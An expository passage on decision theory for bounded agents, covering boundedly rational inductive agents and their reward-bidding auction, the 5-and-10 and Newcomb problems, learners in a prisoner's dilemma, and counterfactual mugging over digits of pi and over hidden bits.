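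A *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, has to meet two conditions. One is that it does not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t) \le 0.$$

This alone puts no constraint on what the agent chooses, because an agent that always takes the worst option and estimates 0 satisfies it. The other condition, coverage, supplies the constraint. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. It may do this finitely many times without any justification. If it goes on rejecting the hypothesis for ever, it must also test it, which means taking the recommended option in an infinite set $M$ of rounds. The hypothesis's record on those tests,

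$$R_T(h) = \sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t - h_t),$$

must then fall towards minus infinity as one goes through the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

The 5-and-10 problem shows how the conditions work together. Taking the five pays 0.5 and taking the ten pays 1. Suppose the agent always takes the five and estimates 0.5. The hypothesis "take the ten, which pays 1" predicts more than the agent's estimate in every round, so the agent has to test it. Every test pays exactly 1, so its record stays at 0, and the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore rise to 1. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn 1 on average, which means taking the ten in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

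A BRIA is safe from Garrabrant's rich trader because a hypothesis that promises no reward for taking the ten cannot stop the agent from following another that promises a reward of 1.

### An auction that meets both conditions

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis has a balance of play money and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, for example $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$ for the $i$-th hypothesis on the list.

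If the agent's estimate is too high, the difference comes out of the winner's balance. Balances never fall below zero, so the total overestimation can never exceed the total allowance paid out. The allowance just given totals about 12.3 after a thousand rounds, or 0.012 per round, and this average keeps shrinking towards zero.

The auction also satisfies coverage. A hypothesis that promises more than the agent's estimate but doesn't win must be short of money. Its allowances add up to infinity, so if it is short of money infinitely often, it must have lost an unlimited amount in the rounds it won, which are its tests.

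The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves, and no BRIA could run within the hypotheses' time limit. If one could, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, so the agent would never test it. The known algorithm for a logical inductor is far slower than the auction, which only has to find the highest bid. Oesterheld explained in a podcast interview with Filan (2023) that each trader's orders depend on the prices, so the algorithm has to search for a whole set of prices that fits the orders those prices produce.

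### Betting on digits of pi

In round $t$ of the paper's worked example, the agent chooses between a payoff equal to the $2^t$-th binary digit of pi and a known sum $x_t$. The digits soon become too remote to compute. An agent that can't predict them should take the digit when $x_t$ is below 1/2 and the known sum when it is above.

One hypothesis recommends the sure sum and promises exactly $x_t$. It always keeps its promise, so from some round onwards the agent's estimate must be at least $x_t$. That still allows the agent to take the sure sum every time. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises $1/2 - \varepsilon$. If the agent cannot tell in advance which digits are 1, its tests of this hypothesis pay 1/2 on average, and the record rises by about $\varepsilon$ per test. The agent must therefore stop rejecting it. This holds for every $\varepsilon$, however small, so in the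 limit

$$e_t \ge \max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ x_t\right).$$

Because the agent may not overestimate, its rewards have to match this on average. If the sure sum alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, for example, the agent must average at least 0.55. Always taking the sure sum gives 0.45 and always taking the digit gives 0.5, so the agent has to learn to switch between them.

The $\varepsilon$ in the promise is needed because the record of a hypothesis that promised exactly 1/2 would wander like a gambler's winnings on fair bets. An agent could then technically satisfy the definition by rejecting the hypothesis only at ever-lower points in its record.

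The example also assumes that digits of pi look random to the agent, which nobody has proved. If a hypothesis in the collection could compute the digits in time, it would promise 1 whenever the digit was 1, and the agent would learn to follow it instead of treating the digit as a fair coin.

### Testing by acting

A logical inductor agent needs a separate exploration rule to keep its expectations accurate. A BRIA has only promises about actions it doesn't take, and it must investigate when a promise exceeds its own estimate, so it doesn't need to explore at a fixed frequency. In the 5-and-10 problem, it takes the ten with a frequency approaching 1, whereas Garrabrant's guarantee still allows an agent to take the five in a proportion $\varepsilon$ of decisions.

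Tests are riskier here than in a market for beliefs. As Oesterheld told Filan, a market can try out an unknown trader with almost no risk, because a trader with very little money hardly moves the prices. But an agent can only test a hypothesis about a decision by doing what it recommends. A BRIA will follow even a disastrous hypothesis infinitely often, though ever more rarely. If asked to name a price for bets on a fair coin, it would name 1/2 with a frequency approaching 1, but it would also name every other available price infinitely often.

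Oesterheld and colleagues show that a simpler learner, which ignores promises and compares only the rules' average past rewards, can favor a worse rule. Suppose the agent chooses between 0.2 and 0.4 in odd rounds and between 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. One rule takes the larger number. The other takes the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one, and otherwise the larger number. If the agent tests the first rule only in odd rounds and the second only in even rounds, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the worse rule looks better. Promises correct this bias. The first rule promises 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds and would deliver both rewards, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it.

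Choosing at random which rule to test would also remove the bias, but only if the environment cannot predict the random choices. The paper concedes that artificial agents can almost always randomise this way, but objects that a theory of rational choice shouldn't depend on it. It also conjectures that a logical inductor combined with randomised actions could be used to build a BRIA.

### Newcomb's problem for a BRIA

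One theorem in the paper covers options with guaranteed payoffs. Suppose some option pays at least $L_t$ whenever the agent takes it, and an efficient hypothesis can identify the option and compute $L_t$. Then in the long run the agent's average reward is at least the average of $L_t$.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right in every round, the hypothesis "one-box, for a million" is correct in every test. The hypothesis "two-box, for a million and a thousand" receives only a thousand each time and runs out of money, so the agent learns to one-box. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, it learns to take the 1/2 because the other option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, BRIAs generally agree with evidential decision theory in such problems, though they don't use its conditional probabilities.

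The theorem applies to one-boxing only if one-boxing also pays well in the test rounds, so the predictor has to foresee the tests. Garrabrant's equal predictor cannot foresee them, so taking the ten pays 0.005 more than taking the five, whatever the predictor's forecast $p$. If the hypotheses can read $p$ before the agent chooses, a hypothesis that recommends the ten can promise its full payoff, $0.010 + 0.1p$, and always deliver it. The theorem then requires the agent to average at least that much, which it can do only by taking the ten almost always. Replacing conditional expectations with promises therefore corrects the false beliefs about untaken actions but does not change the equal-predictor result. However, the auction is deterministic, so a predictor with enough computing power to run it would foresee every test.

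The paper contrasts BRIAs with learners that minimise regret, the usual standard of success in research on repeated choice. Regret is the amount by which a learner's rewards fall short of what the best rule in some set would have earned, with the payoffs of all options held fixed. In the paper's variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes the first option with probability $p$. That option pays $1/4 + p/2$, and the second pays $p/4$ more. The agent's average reward is

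$$\frac14 + \frac p2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{4},$$

which rises from 0.25 at $p=0$ to 0.75 at $p=1$. Its regret is $p^2/4$, which is zero only at $p=0$. A regret minimiser therefore learns to take the second option and gets a third of what it could have had. For an agent that doesn't randomise, $p$ is 1 when it takes the first option and 0 when it takes the second, so a deterministic BRIA learns to take the first. The two-boxer's reply is still available, and the theory doesn't refute it, since it defines no payoff for the option not taken.

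### Two learners in a prisoner's dilemma

When two BRIAs play each other, the definition leaves a great deal open. The paper's folk theorem concerns a game with two players, each with finitely many actions. A player's *maximin* payoff is the most the player can guarantee by fixing one action, whatever the other does. Take any probability distribution $\mathbf{c}$ over pairs of actions that gives both players more than this:

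$$u_i(\mathbf{c}) > \max_{a_i}\min_{a_{-i}} u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \quad\text{for } i = 1, 2.$$

Then, for any two collections of hypotheses, there are BRIAs whose long-run pattern of play comes arbitrarily close to $\mathbf{c}$. Conversely, if the collections contain at least the simplest fixed rules, neither player's long-run average payoff can be below its maximin payoff.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. (Dividing by 3 brings the payoffs into the range from 0 to 1.) The maximin payoff is 1, because a player who defects gets at least 1 and a player who cooperates may get 0. The average payoffs that two BRIAs can approach fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5).

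| Long-run pattern of play | First player's average | Second player's average | Can two BRIAs approach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| The players take turns to defect alone | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Both cooperate in 60% of rounds, only the first defects in 40% | 2.4 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Both cooperate in 20% of rounds, both defect in 80% | 1.2 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Both cooperate in 40% of rounds, only the first defects in 60% | 2.6 | 0.8 | No |

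Cooperation can last even between agents that care only about the current round. The proof relies on when the agents test hypotheses. Suppose both agents cooperate in 96 per cent of rounds and estimate a payoff of 1.9 in every round. The remaining 4 per cent are test rounds, divided equally among the four combinations of a player and an action. In a test round, the player takes that action and tests every hypothesis that recommends it and promises more than 1.9. The other player gives the worst possible response, which in this game is always to defect. The player running the test therefore receives at most 1, and the record of each tested hypothesis falls by at least 0.9. Each player averages 1.97 over all rounds, more than its estimate, so both conditions hold.

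A hypothesis that recommends defection would have earned 3 in an ordinary round, but the agent never tests it there. The definition permits this because it doesn't restrict which rounds the agent uses for tests. The two agents also have to share a schedule of test rounds that their hypotheses cannot predict. The theorem therefore shows only that cooperation is compatible with the definition, not that independently built agents would arrive at it. In the better-known folk theorems for repeated games, by contrast, players cooperate because they fear losing future payoffs.

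Oesterheld told Filan that a BRIA learns to cooperate when it plays an exact copy of itself, because whenever a hypothesis that recommends defection wins one auction, its copy wins the other and both agents get a reward of 1. With less similar agents, he said, a hypothesis might defect at times unrelated to the other auction, for instance depending on the colour of a pixel on a wall, and that would break the cooperation. In his experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. He did not yet know whether cooperation could arise without tuning the auctions to be near copies.

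*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* argues that when logical inductor agents with similar computing power play a game repeatedly, their play converges to a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game. This is a probability distribution over joint moves in which no player, knowing only its own move, would expect to gain by changing it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player a payoff of 1. The argument assumes that, in the limit, an agent's own move tells it nothing about the other's. A reader asked whether anyone had proved this for a non-trivial case, such as two perfectly symmetric players.

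Even these agents can settle on more than one outcome in some games. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In the post's example, a rich trader in one agent's market makes swerving look bad on even days, and a rich trader in the other agent's market does the same on odd days. Each agent learns to swerve on the days when the other goes straight. This pattern probably continues after the traders lose their money, because any exploratory attempt to go straight on the wrong day ends in a crash. The post presents this argument as a plausible sketch and doesn't prove it.

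The folk theorem allows so many outcomes that it doesn't determine which one two agents should aim for. One might insist on average payoffs of (2.4, 1.2) and the other on (1.2, 2.4), a conflict studied in bargaining theory.

### Decisions without a training history

All these guarantees concern the limit of infinitely many rounds. If we replace a BRIA's first million choices and estimates with arbitrary ones, the result is still a BRIA, provided the later rounds are unaffected.

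The wait can be extremely long. Suppose the first hypothesis on the auction's list recommends the five and promises 0.5, and only the tenth recommends the ten. The tenth must save 0.5 from its allowance before it can win. If it receives $1/(100n)$ in round $n$, this takes about $3\times10^{21}$ rounds. Giving the $i$th hypothesis $1/(i^2\sqrt{n})$ instead also satisfies the theory's requirements and cuts the wait to about 660 rounds. However, it raises the limit on average overestimation after a thousand rounds from 0.012 to about 0.10. Oesterheld described the same trade-off to Filan, saying that an agent that funds every hypothesis generously finds good ones sooner but also spends more of its time on nonsense.

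A BRIA is also short-sighted by design. It learns to take a blue box that gives a high reward now even if doing so lowers rewards for the next thousand rounds. Oesterheld suggested having hypotheses promise a discounted sum of future rewards instead. But a hypothesis with a good hundred-step plan would then have to bid less than the plan was worth, because a bad hypothesis might win the auction at step fifty and ruin the plan.

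The most serious objection is that many of the problems in this literature happen only once. Someone who meets Omega for the first time has no earlier encounters to learn from. A partial reply is that the rounds in the theory need not resemble each other. A hypothesis can cover a broad class of decisions and bid zero on the rest, so a rule could earn its money in everyday dealings with people who are good at predicting others and then apply to Omega. This works only if the agent's history contains suitable precedents, and the theory does not guarantee good performance in any particular round.

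The auction could even favour the wrong hypothesis the first time the agent meets Omega. A hypothesis that recommends two-boxing promises a million and a thousand dollars, while one that recommends one-boxing promises only a million. If both can afford their bids, the agent two-boxes. It learns of the mistake only after receiving just a thousand dollars, and the lesson helps only if it meets Omega again.

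The agent's designer could instead solve the problem. Under Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, the right agent is the program that does best among those its hardware can run. This standard applies to single decisions as well as long sequences. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that such programs are generally hard to design, and that the designer may run into the same paradoxes of self-reference that the theory of BRIAs was meant to avoid.

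Programs that can read each other's source code can sometimes cooperate in a single game without any history. Levine (2026) surveys such games in *Math for AI Safety*. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Let $P$ be "both FairBots cooperate". If $P$ is provable, each program eventually finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so $P$ is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, so it proves $P$ by Löb's theorem, the same theorem that kept Demski's agent from crossing the bridge. Two FairBots therefore cooperate the first time they meet. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths about the programs, a FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

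FairBot needs full access to its opponent's code, and it cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates. Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available, and that a logical inductor's price for "the opponent cooperates" would supply one. The agent would still need a rule for acting on that price, and in a single game it would have no past rewards to help it choose one.

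## Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi and with a hidden bit

In counterfactual mugging, which Nesov published in 2009, the agent that pays gets nothing for it, whereas the agent that takes only Box B in Newcomb's problem collects the million itself. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega gives you 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that you would have paid 100 dollars had the coin landed tails. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for the 100 dollars. The coin has landed tails. You never promised Omega anything, and paying will have no other effect.

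Before the toss, a person who would pay can expect to gain

$$\tfrac12\times 10{,}000-\tfrac12\times 100=4{,}950$$

dollars, and a person who would refuse can expect nothing. After tails, paying just means losing 100 dollars. Causal decision theory recommends refusing because paying cannot bring about the prize. Evidential decision theory recommends the same, because paying is no evidence of a prize to someone who already knows how the coin landed. It is common ground that you should bind yourself to pay if you get the chance before the toss. The dispute is about a person who never had that chance.

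An updateless agent pays because it chooses its policy using the beliefs it held before the toss. If $q$ is its probability of heads before the toss, paying is the better policy whenever $10{,}000\,q > 100\,(1-q)$, which simplifies to $q > 1/101$, or just under 1 per cent.

*Two Types of Updatelessness* separates "all-upside" problems from "mixed-upside" ones. In an all-upside problem, such as Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent that follows the earlier policy also benefits from it. In a mixed-upside problem, such as counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to a version of the agent that observed something different. The post suggests that a decision theory could offer good general guarantees for all-upside problems, but that mixed-upside problems require messier compromises.

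The usual defence of paying is that payers do better on average. A sceptic can answer that the average includes the heads case, which the agent knows did not happen, so the defence already assumes that this case should count. A defender can reply that anyone studying the problem is planning while both outcomes are still open, and that plans are meant to guide later choices. Chris Leong and Vladimir Slepnev independently proposed a symmetric variant, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, that makes the sceptic's position harder to defend. Omega asks for 100 dollars however the coin lands, then pays 10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid after the other outcome. A payer ends up with 9,900 dollars either way and a refuser with nothing, so an agent that considers only the actual outcome can do worse in that outcome. This doesn't settle the original problem, where a payer who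 sees tails loses 100 dollars.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Nesov then replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega tells you that the digit is 8 and, since 8 is even, asks for 100 dollars. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you 10,000 dollars, but only if you would have paid had it been even. Nesov was targeting the intuition that a mathematical truth, unlike a coin flip, could not have turned out otherwise.

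At even odds the policy of paying is again worth 4,950 dollars, and it stops being worthwhile once the probability of an odd digit falls below about 1 per cent. But unlike the odds of a fair coin that has not yet landed, this probability can go from one half to zero through calculation alone, without any new observation. The best policy therefore depends on how much the agent has calculated when it chooses.

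It is less clear what Omega is supposed to predict. The next digit, the 10,001st, is 5. Since this digit is odd, Omega has to decide whether to award the prize, and for that it needs to know what the agent would have done had the digit been even. Suppose the agent's program calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. Running the program unchanged would only show Omega that it pays when the digit is odd. Nesov's Omega therefore edits the code. It finds the expression that tests whether the digit is odd, replaces it with "false", and runs the edited program. The edited program refuses to pay, so the agent gets no prize. A program that pays only if the digit is even would refuse if run unchanged, but it pays after the edit. It therefore wins the 10,000 dollars, and since the digit is in fact odd, it never has to pay.

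According to Nesov, Omega alters the agent's state of knowledge in the same way in the coin version, replacing "heads" with "tails" and asking what the agent does next. He also gave a reading that avoids false arithmetic by treating the position of the digit as the random element. Omega can then give the program the number 10,000 instead of 10,001, and the program finds a digit that really is even.

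Omega can change a coin or a position because each is a single input, but a program's knowledge of a digit's parity may be spread through obfuscated code, with no single expression for Omega to replace. Nesov answered that the question itself determines what to change, because asking what the agent would do if the digit were even refers to whatever in the agent represents the digit's parity.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, was not satisfied and asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega used the number 0 in place of the digit, and how Omega would work out what happens when 0 is odd. On further thought he concluded that, for a given program, "what you would do if the digit were even" has no objective answer, because the result depends on how Omega's code carries out the surgery. An agent that knew this code and wanted the prize enough would rewrite itself so that this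 particular Omega computed the right answer. Dai argued that if reflective consistency means never wanting to rewrite oneself in response to such problems, then no decision procedure is reflectively consistent.

Dai himself limited the objection to cases where the agent works out the digit for itself. If Omega instead asks what you would do on being *told* that the digit is even, there is an objective answer, because Omega can run your program with that message as its input. Nesov replied that a digit of pi is only one step harder than a coin, because so little of the agent's other knowledge depends on it. He thought the same idea still applied to the parity of 1, although the surgery would be much harder and its result much less intuitive, because that parity affects almost everything an agent knows about numbers. When another reader asked about a program that pays if it can prove a contradiction,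 Nesov answered that the surgery creates no contradiction, because it replaces one calculation with a constant and leaves a valid program that differs from the original. That works if the agent calculates the digit in only one place, but an agent that checks its result by several methods may be much harder to fool.

Dai also found a reason to pay that doesn't require the agent to care about impossible arithmetic. If Omega makes its predictions by running edited copies, an agent whose calculation gives "even" cannot tell whether it is the original and the digit is even, or an edited copy in a world where the digit is odd. It still doesn't know the parity, so it should decide under that uncertainty. If it is the original, paying costs it 100 dollars, and if it is the copy, paying wins the original 10,000. At even odds, paying is again worth 4,950 dollars. This argument works only if the copy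 cannot discover the true parity. *in defense of open minded udt* treats that as an open question, but expects that an agent in the imagined even-digit case would eventually find that the digit is even.

Readers of Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) ran into the same difficulty. One of them, jacobt, pointed out that if the agent verifies the parity before paying, the prediction is undefined whenever the digit is odd, because the agent would have found that it was odd. A reply proposed that Omega compare the lengths of proofs and go by the statement with the shorter one. Suppose the digit is odd. "If the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are then both vacuously true. But if the agent's program has a line that makes it pay on an even digit, the first can be proved by citing that line, while proving the second requires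 calculating a remote digit of pi. Omega should therefore treat the agent as a payer.

One worry is that the agent could lose the prize through no fault of its own, because someone finds a very short proof of the digit's parity. One answer in the thread was that a mathematical fact may serve as a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. If the "coin" were as obvious as 1 = 1, an agent that could commit beforehand would already know the outcome and would not commit to paying.

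### A version without any false arithmetic

A later forum comment sets up the problem so that nobody has to edit a program or imagine a false digit. It uses the $10^{10}$-th digit of pi. At first everyone, including Omega, can run $10^5$ steps of computation, which we assume is too few to reveal anything about the digit's parity. Later everyone can run $10^{100}$ steps, which is more than enough to calculate the digit.

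At the early time, Omega sets $p$ to its probability that the agent will later pay one dollar, given that the digit is odd. At the later time, if the digit is even, Omega gives the agent ten dollars with probability $p$. If the digit is odd, the agent chooses whether to give Omega one dollar. Omega could be a logical inductor, or a causal decision theorist whose payoff is highest when it sets $p$ this way.

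If Omega is sure that the agent will pay, $p$ is 1 and the policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac12\times 10-\tfrac12\times 1=4.50$$

dollars. If Omega is sure that the agent will refuse, the agent gets nothing. An agent that pays with probability $r$, and whose $r$ Omega estimates correctly, can expect $4.5r$. Omega doesn't have to be very accurate for paying to be the better policy. Half a dollar of expected cost buys five dollars for each unit by which $p$ rises, so it is enough if Omega's forecast for a payer is more than 0.1 higher than its forecast for a refuser.

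Dai's objection does not apply here. Omega makes its forecast while it doesn't know the digit's parity, so the probability given that the digit is odd is an ordinary conditional probability. But paying is no easier to justify afterwards, because an agent that finds the digit is odd knows that Omega chose $p$ long ago and offered the ten dollars only for an even digit.

Suppose a logical inductor agent faces this problem every day with a new digit and calculates the digit before choosing. On odd days, refusing yields 0 and paying yields −1, whatever $p$ was, so the agent learns to refuse. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that foresaw exploration could correct this kind of habit because the exploratory choice and its reward came on the same day. Here the agent can pay only on odd days and collect only on even ones, so exploring never shows it that being likely to pay increases its reward.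 If it pays on 1 per cent of odd days because it explores, and Omega expects this, it averages about 4.5 cents a day. If it paid on 99 per cent of odd days and Omega expected that, it would average about 4.46 dollars a day.

### Writing a successor

Slepnev's post, which grew out of a bargaining puzzle of Dai's, replaces the question of whether to pay with the question of what program to write. An AI has to write a program $P$ that will face counterfactual mugging over the millionth digit of pi. The AI lacks the computing power to calculate the digit, but $P$ will have as much as it needs. Whatever $P$ wins or loses goes to the AI.

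$P$ affects the outcome only through whether it pays when Omega asks, so writing $P$ amounts to choosing one bit. If the AI chooses "pay", it gains 10,000 dollars if the digit is odd and loses 100 if it is even. If it chooses "refuse", it neither gains nor loses. The AI is therefore deciding whether to accept a bet on the digit at those stakes, and it accepts if it thinks odd and even are equally likely. Even if $P$ later proves that the digit is even, it will still pay, because the AI wrote it to do so.

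Now suppose the AI writes no successor, but gains computing power and faces Omega itself. If it calculates the digit and then refuses to pay, it acts differently from the program it would have written earlier. Its earlier self would have replaced it given the chance, so it lacks reflective consistency. To be reflectively consistent, the AI would need to keep its early weights on mathematical possibilities forever, and keep paying even when the digit's parity seems as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. Slepnev found this conclusion startling and asked whether it could be avoided.

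The argument applies to any agent whose uncertainty about mathematics is enough like probability that it will bet on digits. Slepnev noted that logical uncertainty doesn't quite obey the laws of probability, since the axioms settle the digit and no consistent assignment can give the axioms probability 1 and a claim about the digit probability one half. A reader answered that such an assignment is reasonable for someone who hasn't yet done the calculation. A logical inductor can put a price near one half on a digit it cannot yet predict, so the argument applies to an agent that bets at its prices.

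The AI expects to earn more by writing a program that pays than by writing one that calculates the digit and then makes the profitable choice. $P$ has a choice only when the digit is even, and the profitable choice is then to refuse. But a program that refuses when the digit is even gets no prize if the digit is odd, so the AI would be giving up an even chance of 10,000 dollars to avoid an even chance of losing 100. Calculating the digit would help in an ordinary bet, because the program could then accept a winning bet and decline a losing one.

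A more substantial reply in the thread was that calculating differs from observing. An updateless agent normally starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds and learns from an observation only where in that collection it is. It can learn from a calculation that some of those worlds were never possible, which changes the value of every policy it compared. The reader who made this point leaned towards refusing to pay, but admitted not knowing how an agent should balance its views from before and after the calculation. The difference is real, but Slepnev's argument doesn't require the two kinds of uncertainty to be the same, because the AI expects to gain 4,950 dollars by writing a program that pays whether the odds are even for lack of a calculation or for lack of an observation.

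Another reader doubted that the two kinds of ignorance are easy to separate in practice. For example, an ordinary fact might be written on a paper in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Not knowing the fact is ordinary uncertainty about the world, and not knowing the combination is logical uncertainty, but anyone who solves the problem can open the safe and remove both. A rule of paying under one kind of uncertainty and refusing under the other would have to specify which kind applies here.

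Other readers worried about Omega's motives. A coin toss is independent of what Omega wants, but with a digit of pi, Omega could look up the answer first and then announce that even digits lose. Someone had already objected that Nesov's version lets Omega reliably extract money this way, and Nesov had replied that Omega isn't trying to win and would run the game whatever the digit was. In Slepnev's thread, the reader who raised this worry suggested that Omega toss a coin to decide whether to check the digit for oddness or for evenness. The reader would then be willing to pay even if the mathematical fact was as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

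This is a smaller concession than it seems, because if a coin decides which parity loses, the agent only has to care about what would have happened had the coin landed differently, with every digit of pi unchanged. Adding the coin turns the logical version back into the original counterfactual mugging and leaves Slepnev's question about impossible mathematics unanswered.

The discussion then moved to a harder example, with no coin. Omega rewards the agent if the $10^{10}$-th digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5. It chose these numbers because people have ten fingers and because of the alphabet positions of letters in the words "reward" and "punish". The same reader answered that, if one could verify that this was the only reason, one should treat the reward as a random event with probability 0.3, even if Omega had used the tenth digit instead. So this reader was willing to ignore a known digit after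 all, provided that Omega had chosen its terms without regard to it. The proviso is sensible, because without it anybody could repeatedly take 100 dollars from the agent by naming a true mathematical statement and describing a prize the agent would have received if the statement had been false.

Slepnev's argument also depends on when the AI writes the program. If the AI had already calculated that the digit was even, it would put the probability of an odd digit below the 1 per cent threshold and write a program that refuses to pay. The argument therefore requires an agent to pay only if it was still uncertain of the relevant fact when it fixed its policy. One commenter worried that this moment seemed arbitrary, since two updateless agents that fixed their weights at different times might fail to coordinate when they otherwise could have.

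A further reply in the thread separated the question of what kind of AI to write from that of what decision theory to follow. It called a fixed logical prior, a set of early weights on mathematical possibilities that the agent never revises, very likely the right answer to the first question. The second, which it attributed to Dai, seemed much harder. The successor argument is persuasive to a designer who still thinks the digit is equally likely to be odd or even. It is less persuasive to an agent that wasn't designed with a fixed logical prior and already has the proof, because that agent learns from it only that an earlier self would have preferred a different successor.

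### A bit that the predictor doesn't know

Garrabrant's second obstacle for logical inductor agents, which he called "no updatelessness for computations", adds a secret to his version of Newcomb's problem. Each day has a bit $b_n$, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows the bit when it chooses between the five and the ten. The predictor has a far more powerful logical inductor, with prices $Q_n$, but learns each bit only much later. The day's utility is

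$$U_n=\frac{A_n+b_n\cdot 100\cdot Q_n(A_n=5\mid b_n=0)}{1000}.$$

When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor predicts that the agent would have taken the five had the bit been 0. When the bit is 0, the agent gets only the bill it takes. A bit of 0 thus corresponds to Omega asking for 100 dollars, and taking the five corresponds to paying.

Each bit is the truth value of a sentence that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove, and the values are random and independent. The predictor therefore cannot work out a bit with more computation. Garrabrant also assumes that the predictor knows exactly what the agent would do if given either value. Because the agent receives the bit as an input, the question of what it would do has an objective answer of the kind that Dai accepted.

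An agent has four policies to choose from:

| Bill taken if the bit is 0 | Bill taken if the bit is 1 | Payoff if the bit is 0 | Payoff if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | Ten | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Five | Ten | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Five | Five | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Ten | Five | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

The best policy is to take the five when the bit is 0 and the ten when it is 1. A logical inductor agent that knows the bit learns to take the ten in both cases and gets less than a fifth as much. When the bit is 0, the second part of the formula vanishes and the ten pays 0.005 more. When the bit is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done with a 0, which it can no longer affect, so the ten again pays 0.005 more. Exploring doesn't correct this, because an exploratory five on a day with a 0 just costs the agent 0.005. (The argument takes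 for granted that exploring on a day with a 1 is no sign that the agent would also have explored had the bit been 0.)

The agent would do better if it never saw the bit. It would then have to take the same bill in both cases, much as in Newcomb's problem with a predictor that foresees exploration. Taking the five would average $(5+50)/1000 = 0.055$ and taking the ten 0.010, so the agent would learn to take the five. (Garrabrant writes that it would take the ten, the slip noted earlier.) Seeing the bit therefore lowers the agent's average payoff by 0.045 a day, although it would raise the average payoff of an agent with the best policy by 0.0025.

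An agent that hasn't yet seen the day's bit, but knows that it will take the ten either way, has good reason to commit to taking the five if the bit is 0. This is the same failure of reflective consistency that Slepnev described. An agent with an ordinary probability distribution over the bits can solve the problem by going back to the distribution it held before it saw the bit, comparing the four policies and following the best one. Garrabrant could not give a logical inductor agent the same instruction, because its beliefs don't come from a fixed prior that it could return to.

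### Hiding a low card

Garrabrant thought this problem was common, although it looks contrived. Someone who has no secret today may still refuse to answer questions, even if it hurts them somewhat socially, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have a secret. He said poker is all about this.

Demski and Garrabrant reduce the idea to a game with one card. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability $p$ that the card is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses $p^2$ if it is low and $(1-p)^2$ if it is high, so he does best by stating his true belief. Bob is in the next room and cannot see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she reasons. They will play only once, and Alice has drawn a low card.

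Before the draw, Alice would want to commit to always hiding her card. She loses nothing when she shows a low card, because Bob then states 0. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, so she loses a whole dollar with a high card and 50 cents on average. If she always hides her card, Bob states one half and she loses 25 cents each time.

Showing low cards only some of the time is a partial version of the same mistake. If Alice shows a low card with probability $r$ and Bob knows this, he gives a hidden card a probability of $1/(2-r)$ of being high. Her average loss is

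$$\frac{1}{2(2-r)},$$

which rises steadily from 25 cents when she never shows a low card to 50 cents when she always does.

The game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging. When Alice hides a low card, she pays 25 cents that she could have saved, but the same policy means she would have lost 75 cents less with a high card. At even odds, hiding costs her 12.5 cents on average and gains her 37.5, so the policy saves her 25 cents on average.

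The calculation stays the same if Alice and Bob replace the card with the parity of a digit of pi that she has calculated and he cannot. Bob doesn't know the digit, so he never has to imagine that arithmetic is false. Alice may have a proof that it is "low" when she decides whether to show him. Garrabrant preferred the card game to the original problem because counterfactual mugging can feel like an attempt to trick you. In the card game, Alice herself creates the situation by wanting to keep a secret from someone who knows how she thinks.

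## Building a prior over mathematics that is never updated

Slepnev's successor argument requires an agent to keep using its early weights on mathematical possibilities even after it can calculate the truth. He brought the question of what those weights could consist of to a 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked on it with the researcher Paul Christiano. Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) gives the agent two tasks. It should pay in counterfactual mugging over a digit of pi, but if offered an ordinary bet on the same digit, it should calculate the digit and accept only if it would win.

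Either task is easy on its own. An agent that updates on its calculations bets well but refuses to pay Omega. If the agent instead always treats the digit as a coin toss, it pays Omega, but it also bets as if it couldn't work out the digit.

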